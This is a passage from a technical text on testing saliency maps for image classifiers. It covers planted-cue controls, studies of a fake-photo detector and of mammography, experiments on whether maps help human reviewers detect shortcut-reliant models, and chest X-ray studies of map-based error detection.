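One way to know which part of an image a network uses is to train it on a cue that decides the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label, and the maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. The highlighting is the more useful result for an auditor, because the two trained networks receive the same image and ought to have different maps. With the masked VGG-16 described earlier, the auditor instead knows a zone that the network can't use.

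For the X-ray classifier, the auditor could print a small bright token on 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of the others, then train a network of the same design on them. The network may not learn to use the token, even though the token is correlated with pneumonia in the training data. So before looking at any map, the auditor should add the token to new X-rays and remove it from others to confirm that this changes the logit.

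The edge detector would highlight the token in every X-ray, so a bright token on the map proves little by itself. The auditor also needs a twin network, trained on X-rays where the token appears equally often with and without pneumonia. If the token receives 6% of the scores in the first network and 0.5% in the twin, the method responds to how the network uses the token, but if it receives 6% in both, the method responds to what the token looks like.

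If a method succeeds with planted tokens, that supports using it to look for similar cues that are small, local and strongly tied to the label. The marker may be a weaker cue that the classifier combines with signs of disease, so the test is worth repeating with the token on, say, 60% of one group and 40% of the other. The auditor can't learn from planted tokens how a map behaves when the cue is a property of the whole image.

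### Testing maps of a detector of AI-generated photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which people can now fake with an image generator. The researchers built a detector for these fakes and asked whether a saliency map could serve as evidence when a customer appeals.

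The researchers first had to stop the detector from relying on differences in file format. They collected 169,751 real photographs and 16,776 generated ones, and their strongest network separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999 (1 is perfect). But the real and generated photographs were in different file formats, and when the researchers converted the generated ones to match, the score fell to 0.7254. They retrained on the converted images, but the new network had learned to recognise the conversion and detected only 24.7% of generated photographs in their original files. They finally converted both kinds of image in the same way and selected a detector trained on those. They kept the weaker, partly corrected detector in the study for comparison.

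They then compared attribution methods with three **model-blind controls**: random noise, a centred blob and an edge drawing of the photograph. In the deletion test, they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the average drop in the detector's output. They accepted a map only if it beat the best control on the same images and the lower end of the 95% interval for its advantage was above zero. For the deletion test, they used random noise as the best control.

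On the selected detector, 12 of 15 attribution methods passed on 200 photographs with a locally edited region, and 8 passed on 60 fully generated photographs. The other two maps tested, the centred blob and the edge drawing, failed on both sets. The three attribution methods that failed on edited photographs were all variants of Grad-CAM, and none of them passed on generated photographs either. The table shows a selection of the results. Pixel precision is 1 if every edited pixel scores higher than every other pixel.

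| Map | Deletion: advantage over random, edited photographs | Deletion: advantage over random, generated photographs | Pixel precision on the edited region | Peak inside the edited region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 | 42.0% |
| Region ensemble (the researchers' own) | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 | 17.0% |
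| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 | 9.8% |
| Centred blob (control) | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edge drawing (control) | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Random noise (control) | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |

Without the controls, the two columns on the right would have been badly misleading. The edge drawing and the centred blob are both made without using the detector, yet the edge drawing had its peak inside the edited region more often than any method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs, and the blob matched the best method on pixel precision. The edits tend to be near the middle of the picture, and the largest have little room to be anywhere else.

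The failure of Grad-CAM doesn't carry over to a convolutional pneumonia classifier, because this detector is built on a transformer.

In an earlier run on the weaker detector, which covered 12 attribution methods and the three controls, no map did better than random noise on edited photographs. Two methods did better on generated photographs, about as many as would be expected by chance among so many comparisons. Kuturin and colleagues explain that this detector called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real, so its output hardly depended on the images and there was little for a map to explain. They conclude that a ranking of attribution methods on one detector can't be carried over to another. The intervals on the weaker detector were also very wide. Occlusion's ran from −0.57 to 0.23, compared with 0.139 to 0.220 on the selected detector, so the earlier run could have missed advantages of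 the size found later.

A map that passes the test may still not explain the model. The researchers call their rule necessary but not sufficient, since a passing map has passed only one test, with one kind of filling, on one sample. They recommend their own map for locating edits and don't claim that it explains the detector. The results for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, support this caution. The researchers trained only a small network to detect fakes, on top of a ready-made image encoder whose weights they left unchanged. Rollout uses only the encoder, so its map would be the same if the small network had random weights. It still came third in the deletion test on both kinds of photograph. It probably marks places that matter to many networks with this encoder.

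The choice of control also affects how many maps pass. On edited photographs, the centred blob did better than random noise by 0.037, though the difference could be chance. The weakest map that passed had an advantage of 0.045 over random noise, so it might not have passed against the blob.

The deletion test favours occlusion because both measure the effect of blurring. When the researchers filled the deleted regions with the average colour instead of blurring them on the weaker detector, their own region-based maps went from scoring worse than random noise to scoring better. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, so this is better seen as a sign that the test was uninformative on that detector than as a real reversal. They didn't repeat the check on the selected detector.

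Some methods produced useless maps without giving an error message. One returned a blank map for every photograph because the software didn't pass it the gradients it needed. RISE had the largest deletion advantage on edited photographs, 0.177, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained a positive score, so its localisation results mean little. An auditor should count blank maps before averaging the results.

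The edited regions were also less certain than they looked, because one editing tool changed many pixels outside the region the researchers had asked it to change. For that tool, the median share of the changed area that lay outside the requested region was 34.5%, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. A faithful map that marked those outside changes would have lost points. The study didn't involve moderators, so it doesn't show whether a map that passes would help anyone decide an appeal.

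### Checking whether maps are worse for one group

Jaheen asked whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The study used 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion that a radiologist had outlined. Three kinds of convolutional network learned to tell malignant from benign lesions. The maps for each view came from networks that had not been trained on that patient's images.

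The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion, or within 5 mm of it, in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of non-dense ones. A randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the chance hit rate doesn't explain the gap. But the types of cancer also differed. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense ones, and their lift was 1.81 bits lower than that of solid masses.

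A regression then compared dense and non-dense breasts, controlling for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and similar factors. The table shows the value for dense breasts minus the value for non-dense breasts.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, before adjustment (bits) | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| Lift, after adjustment (bits) | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |
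| Hits per 100 cancers, before adjustment | −14.1 | −10.4 | −12.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, after adjustment | −7.6 | −3.7 | −6.8 |

Only occlusion's gap in lift, −0.56 bits, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it came mostly from one of the three networks. The regression also assumed that lesion type affects all three methods equally, which fitted the data poorly. Without that assumption, the gaps were all about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

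Whether the adjusted figures are fair depends on why the groups differ. If dense tissue hides masses so that radiologists find mostly calcifications, lesion type is partly a result of density, and adjusting for it removes some of density's effect. Adjusting only for factors that causally precede density, such as breast size and how the image was made, left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. Patients with dense breasts get worse maps either way, but the adjustment changes which cause seems likely.

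Three controls help to find that cause. The first is a **conspicuity map**, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, without using a network. Its lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are harder to see. All three methods had larger gaps than this before adjustment, but only occlusion's excess was significant after correction.

Networks with random weights showed no gap between dense and non-dense breasts, so the gap depends on what the networks learned. Jaheen ran this check with Grad-CAM on all the networks and with integrated gradients on one.

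The **lesion-reliance test** resembles the earlier comparison with a matched place. The software fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measures the drop in the logit. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This difference was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, or 0.24 lower after adjustment, so the networks relied less on the lesion there. They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 against 0.820. When a map misses a tumour in a dense breast, the error may therefore be in the network rather than the map.

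The study covers a single collection of digitised film and includes only lesions that a radiologist had found, so it provides no evidence about cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

### Which test to use

The tests answer different questions, so an auditor should begin with the question.

| Audit question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method respond to this network's weights at all? | Randomise all the weights and compare the maps in the form reviewers will see | Noise also changes, and the highlighted place may be wrong |
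| Do the highlighted places affect this network's output more than other places? | Deletion and insertion, with noise, blob and edge controls and at least two fillings | Which property of the place matters, and whether places work together |
| Does the map find information that a newly trained network would need? | ROAR | Whether the audited network uses that information |
| Does the map fall on a region that experts have marked? | Localisation score, corrected for chance and compared with a blob and an edge drawing | Whether the network uses the region |
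| Could this method reveal a shortcut of the kind suspected? | Planted cue, with a twin network that has no reason to use it | Whether the audited network has such a shortcut |
| Are maps worse for one group of patients? | Localisation gap before and after adjusting for case mix, with conspicuity, random-weight and lesion-reliance controls | Whether the factors adjusted for are causes or effects of belonging to the group |
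| Does this network rely on the hospital marker? | Edit the marker and a matched place, and compare the logits | Cues that nobody thought to edit |

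## Testing whether maps help reviewers find faults in a model

A map of the pneumonia classifier can pass every test of whether it reflects the model and still not help a reviewer. The reviewer may overlook a highlighted hospital marker, or see it and not realize that it points to a fault. A reviewer may also see a highlighted marker on the map of a classifier that works properly and report a fault that doesn't exist. To find out how often people make these errors, researchers have to give them maps and compare their conclusions with whether the model actually has the fault.

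### Two kinds of experiment

Some researchers use forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, as Shitole and colleagues did to test their structured attention graphs. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers don't need to know how the model works, because they can check the predictions against its actual output.

A fault-finding experiment is closer to an audit. Researchers plant a cue or another defect in a model, as in the planted-cue test described earlier, and ask participants whether the model is fit for use or what is wrong with it.

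Both designs need a group that does the same task without maps. If a network is right on 90% of the test images, a participant who always predicts the correct label will score 90% without learning anything about the network. In fault-finding, the question itself can make people suspicious. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants judged the classifier from ten of its predictions, then saw explanations of those predictions and judged it again. They trusted it less the second time. The explanations may well have caused this, but some participants might have grown warier just from being asked twice. A group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown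 how many.

### Predicting a network's output from examples

Alqaraawi and colleagues included such a group in their experiment. Their 64 participants, who all had a technical background, predicted whether a VGG-16 network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six animals it had found, three it had missed and three it had reported by mistake. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples. Independently, half saw bar charts of the network's scores, which made four groups. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

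Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra right answer over 14 questions. Showing participants the scores made no significant difference, with or without maps.

Participants expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time. Overall, participants' predictions were correct for 79.4% of the animals the network found, 46.9% of those it reported by mistake and 36.7% of those it missed. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the mistaken reports and the misses, 49.2% and 43.8%, in a passage about performance with maps. If these figures describe only the participants who had maps, we can calculate the rest. Maps would have made almost no difference where the network was right (79.7% with maps, 79.2%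 without), and most of the gain would have come from the animals it missed (43.8% with maps, 29.7% without). That would help auditors, who are looking for errors. But this is a reconstruction, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of outcome.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of those named by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by people who didn't. For horses, people without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. The maps directed attention, but not necessarily to the right features, because a network may also respond to contrast or lighting, which a map can't localise. A reviewer with maps of the pneumonia classifier might similarly stop thinking about the exposure of the X-rays.

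### One task, three things to understand

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps for images, from 52 publications found up to February 2024. Three of the experiments, by Colin, Fel, Cadène and Serre, help explain why results in this field disagree so much. In all three, participants learned from maps and then predicted a classifier's output, but had to understand something different each time. One classifier had a bias to discover. Another distinguished two similar kinds of leaf using features that participants had to work out. A third often confused two similar species of fox.

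Maps helped participants with the bias and leaf tasks but not the fox task. Müller suggests that the maps for correct and incorrect fox predictions looked almost identical. If a network uses the face to identify both species, people can't tell from a map that highlights the face which species the network will predict.

Colin and colleagues also tested control maps that marked the conspicuous parts of each image without using the classifier. People who saw these maps predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people who saw no map, so the real maps didn't help simply by highlighting something.

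It is less clear that maps that score better on automatic tests lead to better predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the two. For some sets of images, more faithful maps even went with worse predictions, possibly because those maps were more complicated. Kares and colleagues compared three attribution methods on ImageNet photographs using people's ratings, people's performance and automatic metrics, and found that the best method depended on the kind of evaluation. Neither study can isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods' maps also differ in detail and clutter.

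### How accurate the highlighting has to be

Baer and colleagues therefore varied the accuracy of the map and kept its appearance the same. They asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve was a randomly wandering line with a peak (class A) or dip (class B) added at a random position, and coloured highlighting marked the part the AI had supposedly used. The researchers had written the classification rule themselves rather than using a network, so they knew exactly which part of the curve should be highlighted and could shift the highlighting away from it by a set amount.

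The highlighting didn't reveal the class, so participants had to examine the curve underneath. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Share of the highlighting on the true region | Participants | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
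| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with perfect highlighting. At 85%, it was 6.6 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the result was inconclusive. Accuracy fell little further between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. It could also be a floor effect, because participants at 70% were already scoring close to chance.

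Even perfect highlighting helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw it, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%. Twelve of those 23 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have understood the pattern but found it hard to describe. In an audit, though, the description matters more than the predictions. A reviewer who could predict the pneumonia classifier's outputs might still report that it relies on the edge of the lung when it actually relies on the marker, and the developer would then try to fix the wrong thing.

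Across all four groups, 23 participants described the highlighting but no feature of the curve, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas. They seem to have treated the map as the explanation instead of as a guide to where to look.

The experiment has no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the shifted highlighting misled people or gave them no useful information. The simulated AI was also always right, so an accurate map always highlighted the proper evidence. When a classifier uses a shortcut, an accurate map highlights something that looks wrong. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the map separately to see how people respond.

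### Finding planted defects

In 2020, Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim asked people how strongly they would recommend various classifiers for sale. According to Müller, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a classifier that relied on a spurious cue and more likely to recommend a normal one. But these participants didn't fully reject the biased classifier, and the researchers concluded that the maps were of limited value.

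The maps didn't help with other defects, such as wrong labels in the training data, weights reset to random values, or images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the classifier by its predicted labels. (Müller credits this comparison to a 2022 paper by some of the same researchers, but that paper planted only spurious cues, so the comparison probably comes from the 2020 experiment.) Judging by predicted labels is sensible when they are plainly wrong, but it fails when a model uses a shortcut that gives the right answers on the images at hand, as the hospital marker might.

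In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case in which the reviewer doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs on images in which one class carried a cue. The cue was a tag (a hospital's initials on the hand X-rays), a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that a classifier had not assigned to that class. If this switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, they counted the classifier as relying on the cue. They counted a classifier as sound if the figure was below 10% for all three cues and every class.

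The test compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.56 for sound ones. On dog photographs, the maps of sound classifiers scored slightly higher than those of classifiers that relied on the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. So a reviewer who knew to look for the tag, and saw it bright on the map, would have learned little about whether the classifier used it. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because two maps can look similar just by being dark over most of the image. Classifiers that relied on the blurred background scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across all the attribution methods.

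A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may choose images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that sound and tag-reliant classifiers gave for such images, and they conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarity between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly what they call weak. But the reviewer of a real classifier has no sound version to compare it with, and two sound networks can also give different maps. This suggests computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that goes with it. For the pneumonia classifier, that means the pneumonia logit on X-rays with the marker of the hospital where pneumonia was common.

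### Reviewers with and without a warning

The same paper reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which scores how strongly a class depends on a concept defined by example images, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

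| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Classifier with shortcut, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw maps gave the classifier with the shortcut a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues mark this result as statistically significant. The sound classifier's median stayed at 4, so the maps had some use. The paper still concludes that none of the methods was effective without a warning, because participants never conclusively rejected the faulty classifier. This is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model from being used, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

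Participants who saw influential training images gave the faulty classifier a 3, but they gave the sound classifier a 3 as well. They were more cautious without being better at telling the two classifiers apart. An experiment with only the faulty classifier would have made the images look helpful, which is why experiments must include sound models too.

Participants who had been warned rejected the faulty classifier only when they had TCAV scores. With maps, participants rated the faulty classifier the same with and without the warning. TCAV can score the cue itself, but only if someone has thought to define it as a concept.

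### Where maps helped and where they didn't

Of the experiments that Müller reviewed, 47 compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55.3% of them, made no difference in 70.2% and reduced it in 29.8%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one experiment can have several outcomes, and they don't show how large the effects were. Müller found a clearer pattern after sorting the experiments by what participants had to understand. Maps helped more often when the task was about the model than when it was to classify the image. The table covers tasks about the model.

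| What participants had to work out | Result with maps |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image affected the output | Helped |
| Whether the model relied on a spurious cue | Usually helped, though people often stopped short of rejecting the model |
| Which visible features let the model separate two similar classes | Helped in both publications that tested it |
| Which features affect how well the model performs | Mixed |
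| Why the model confuses two similar classes | Didn't help |
| Whether labels were wrong, weights had been reset or images were of an unfamiliar kind | Didn't help |

Müller concludes that maps are useful when the cause of an error has a location, such as a tag in the corner or snow in the background. A subtle difference between two foxes' faces has no such location, because the network uses the face either way.

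A 2020 experiment by Shen and Huang doesn't fit this rule well. People had to guess which wrong label a classifier had given, and maps made their guesses less accurate when the error came from something in the background. The task may explain this, because seeing that a classifier used the background is enough to raise doubts about it but not enough to predict the label it chose.

Müller calls the evidence on spurious cues the most consistent. It comes from eight publications, which are not fully independent. Two are the 2020 and 2022 papers by Adebayo and others, and another two share several authors, including Colin and Fel. Two more rely on professional developers' own accounts of their work. These developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using, and sometimes exposed a problem even when the model's predictions were correct.

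The same research also found that some developers stopped looking after a few maps showed them one apparent problem, and it wasn't always clear whether the problem affected the whole dataset. In a 2023 experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, maps were more useful for showing that a classifier relied on an artefact in the data than for showing that it didn't. People did better than chance with the attribution method Grad-CAM but not with another method, integrated gradients. In a 2018 experiment by Kim and colleagues, maps sometimes failed to show people whether a classifier used the content of a picture or a caption printed on it, a problem similar to that of the hospital marker.

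Maps tended to be most useful for images the model got wrong. One explanation is that people assume a model finds an image easy if they find it easy themselves, and the map corrects this assumption. For images the model got right, the maps in these experiments didn't help or even did harm. Auditors usually see a shortcut on X-rays where the marker correctly predicts the disease, which makes the shortcut look harmless, so it is worth looking for X-rays where the marker predicts the disease incorrectly.

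In all six publications that tried it, adding information about what the model detected at a location worked better than showing a map alone. One way to do this was to show other images that contained what the model had found there. The structured attention graphs described earlier also worked better than ordinary heatmaps by adding information. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to bring out the strengths of their own new method.

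### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they like a map is much easier than testing what they can do with it. Baer and colleagues did both. Their participants rated five statements, including that they understood how the AI works and that the explanation seemed complete. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of people's predictions (0.24 at most, averaged over the four groups). The ratings seem to measure a general impression of the explanation.

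With perfect highlighting, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. When 70% of the highlighting was in the right place, 40% still agreed, and when 55% was, 37% did. Yet both of these groups predicted hardly better than chance, and nobody in either got more than 15 of 20 right. Participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting, where the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In an audit, nobody knows in advance how accurate the map is, so reviewers' ratings can't be assumed to reflect how well they predict the model.

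Ratings can also lead to the wrong choice of method. Müller cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the better of two kinds of explanation depended on whether the researchers asked for opinions or measured performance. More trust is good only if the model deserves it, so a map that raises trust in the pneumonia classifier does harm if the classifier relies on the marker. The recommendation ratings collected by Adebayo and colleagues are also opinions, but the researchers knew which models were faulty, so we can check whether people rated the sound model higher than the faulty one.

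### What a sound study needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether maps would help its reviewers find shortcuts in X-ray classifiers. It could train several classifiers with different planted cues, some small and local, like the marker, and others spread over the whole image, like compression. It would then add the cues to images and remove them to confirm which classifiers use them. Reviewers should not know which cues are possible. Some classifiers could contain two cues, to test whether reviewers stop after finding one.

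About half of the classifiers should have no planted cue, and the same edits should confirm that they don't respond to any such cue. Suppose there are ten faulty classifiers and ten sound ones. Without maps, reviewers flag five of the faulty ones and two of the sound ones. With maps, they flag eight of the faulty ones and five of the sound ones. The maps help reviewers find three more faults but also lead to three more false alarms. If the study included only faulty classifiers, the false alarms would be missed and the maps would seem a clear success.

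Reviewers without maps should see the same X-rays and predictions as those with maps, for the same length of time. A third group could get maps that don't depend on the model, such as edge drawings, to test whether any highlighting would have helped as much. Giving the no-map group another tool, such as a table of error rates by hospital, would make the comparison fairer still, because an auditor who gives up maps would use the time for something else.

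All reviewers should say what they think each classifier relies on, as well as whether they would approve it. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a classifier for a reason unrelated to its fault counts as a success.

The study also needs enough people. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the groups differed by 5.6 percentage points, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 11. If the true difference is that size, an experiment with 32 people with maps and 32 without has only slightly more than an even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the usual formula gives:

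n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 11² / 5.6² ≈ 60

A study needs more participants if its outcome is yes or no. If half of the reviewers would find a fault without maps and 65% would find it with them, and each reviewer judges one classifier, the study needs about 170 people in each group. Having each person judge several classifiers reduces that number, though one person's answers aren't independent. With too few people, a useful map can easily appear to make no difference, which may explain some of the null results in Müller's review.

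Much of the existing research falls short of this. Only 52.9% of the experiments in the review reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 61.8% used laypeople and 5.9% used AI experts, mostly with everyday photographs that anyone can classify. A layperson knows that snow isn't part of a wolf, but might not know whether a bright line in a chest X-ray is a sign of disease, a tube or a scratch on the detector. Reviewers who do know may learn more from the same map, or find it easier to invent a medical reason for whatever it highlights.

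## Using maps to review single decisions

A radiologist using a classifier sees one X-ray at a time, with a prediction and perhaps a map, and has to accept or reject the prediction without knowing the correct answer. Many researchers assume that when a prediction is wrong, the map will highlight the wrong part of the image. If so, a map that highlights a hazy part of the lung would support a prediction of pneumonia, and one that highlights the hospital marker would cast doubt on it.

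The evidence that a map can help reveal a wrong prediction is often just a few example maps. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (2026) shows examples from a bone-tumour classifier and reports that the maps missed the relevant regions when the classifier was wrong. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), the researchers applied the same idea when they advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lay beyond the edge of the tumour or if the map was mostly blue.

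### Wrong decisions with good maps, right decisions with odd ones

A classifier can respond to the right part of an image and still be wrong. Heart failure, like pneumonia, can make the lungs look hazy, because fluid collects in them. If the pneumonia classifier mistakes this fluid for an infection, the map will highlight the haze, just as it would in a patient with pneumonia.

The map can also look odd when the decision is right. Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia because of the marker, and the patient does have pneumonia. If the map highlights the marker, that is a good reason to investigate the classifier, but a reviewer who rejects the prediction because of it will get this patient's diagnosis wrong.

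How much a map helps depends on how often misplaced maps come with wrong decisions and how often they come with right ones. Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia in 100 X-rays and is wrong about 40 of them. The map is misplaced in 8 of the 40 wrong cases and in 6 of the 60 right ones. Of the 14 misplaced maps, 8 (57%) come with a wrong prediction, so a misplaced map is a weak warning. Of the 86 well-placed maps, 32 (37%) come with a wrong prediction, which is only slightly below the 40% error rate the reviewer would expect without a map. A reviewer who accepts every prediction with a well-placed map accepts 32 of the 40 errors.

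### A test at three sites

To measure this relationship, Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then tested them on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model labeled up to 12 findings per X-ray, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

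The researchers reduced each map to an enrichment score, which is the chest's share of the heat divided by its share of the image. They then compared how well this score and the model's confidence separated right flags from wrong ones. They measured confidence by how far the model's output was above the threshold for a flag. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and measure | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
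|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: AUC of confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121: AUC of enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121: change in AUC from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: AUC of enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer: change in AUC from adding enrichment | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

For the rows that show a change, the researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and how closely its outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. The 95% intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for both models at every site.

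In Hanoi, enrichment made the DenseNet-121's error detector worse because the relationship between maps and errors had reversed. At the NIH, once confidence was taken into account, flags with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct. Refitting the detector on Hanoi's own data corrected the direction, but the gain was only 0.009, with an interval that included zero.

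Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings at each hospital. For example, maps for an enlarged heart might concentrate heat on the chest more than maps for another finding do. Concentrated heat would then appear to go with correct decisions at a hospital where most heart flags are right, and with errors at one where most are wrong, even if the maps can't be used to tell which heart flags are wrong. When the researchers looked at each finding at each site separately, enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations for the DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer.

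The maps also did worse than radiologists at marking the finding itself. On 520 findings at Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the region 88.8% of the time. (The maps' rates still need comparing with chance, as explained earlier.)

Even when a model correctly flagged a finding, the map's peak often fell outside it. Among all the findings radiologists outlined at Stanford, the peak fell inside the outline for 68.7% of those the DenseNet-121 flagged and 15.1% of those the transformer flagged. A reviewer who rejected every flag with its peak outside the outline would have rejected almost a third of the DenseNet-121's correct flags and most of the transformer's.

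This study tested a score computed from the maps. The score counts heat anywhere in the chest as correctly placed, even heat on the left lung when only the right is diseased. A radiologist could make a finer judgement, but the study didn't test how well human readers would do. It does show that an automatic alarm based on heat outside the chest would have been almost useless for these models.

Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong, but a more dependable one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. That share fell to 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and to 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, the share of wrong flags was slightly higher in the half with the highest enrichment (64.8%) than among all flags (63.6%).

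A reviewer who sees maps only for flagged findings also gets no warning about missed ones. With the threshold set at the NIH, the DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford. Enrichment did help detect missed findings after the researchers refitted the detector with a hospital's own labelled cases, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. But they recommend using such cases to reset the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

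### Clinicians shown a biased model

The most relevant experiment with people is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

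Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then diagnosed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants also saw maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
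| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

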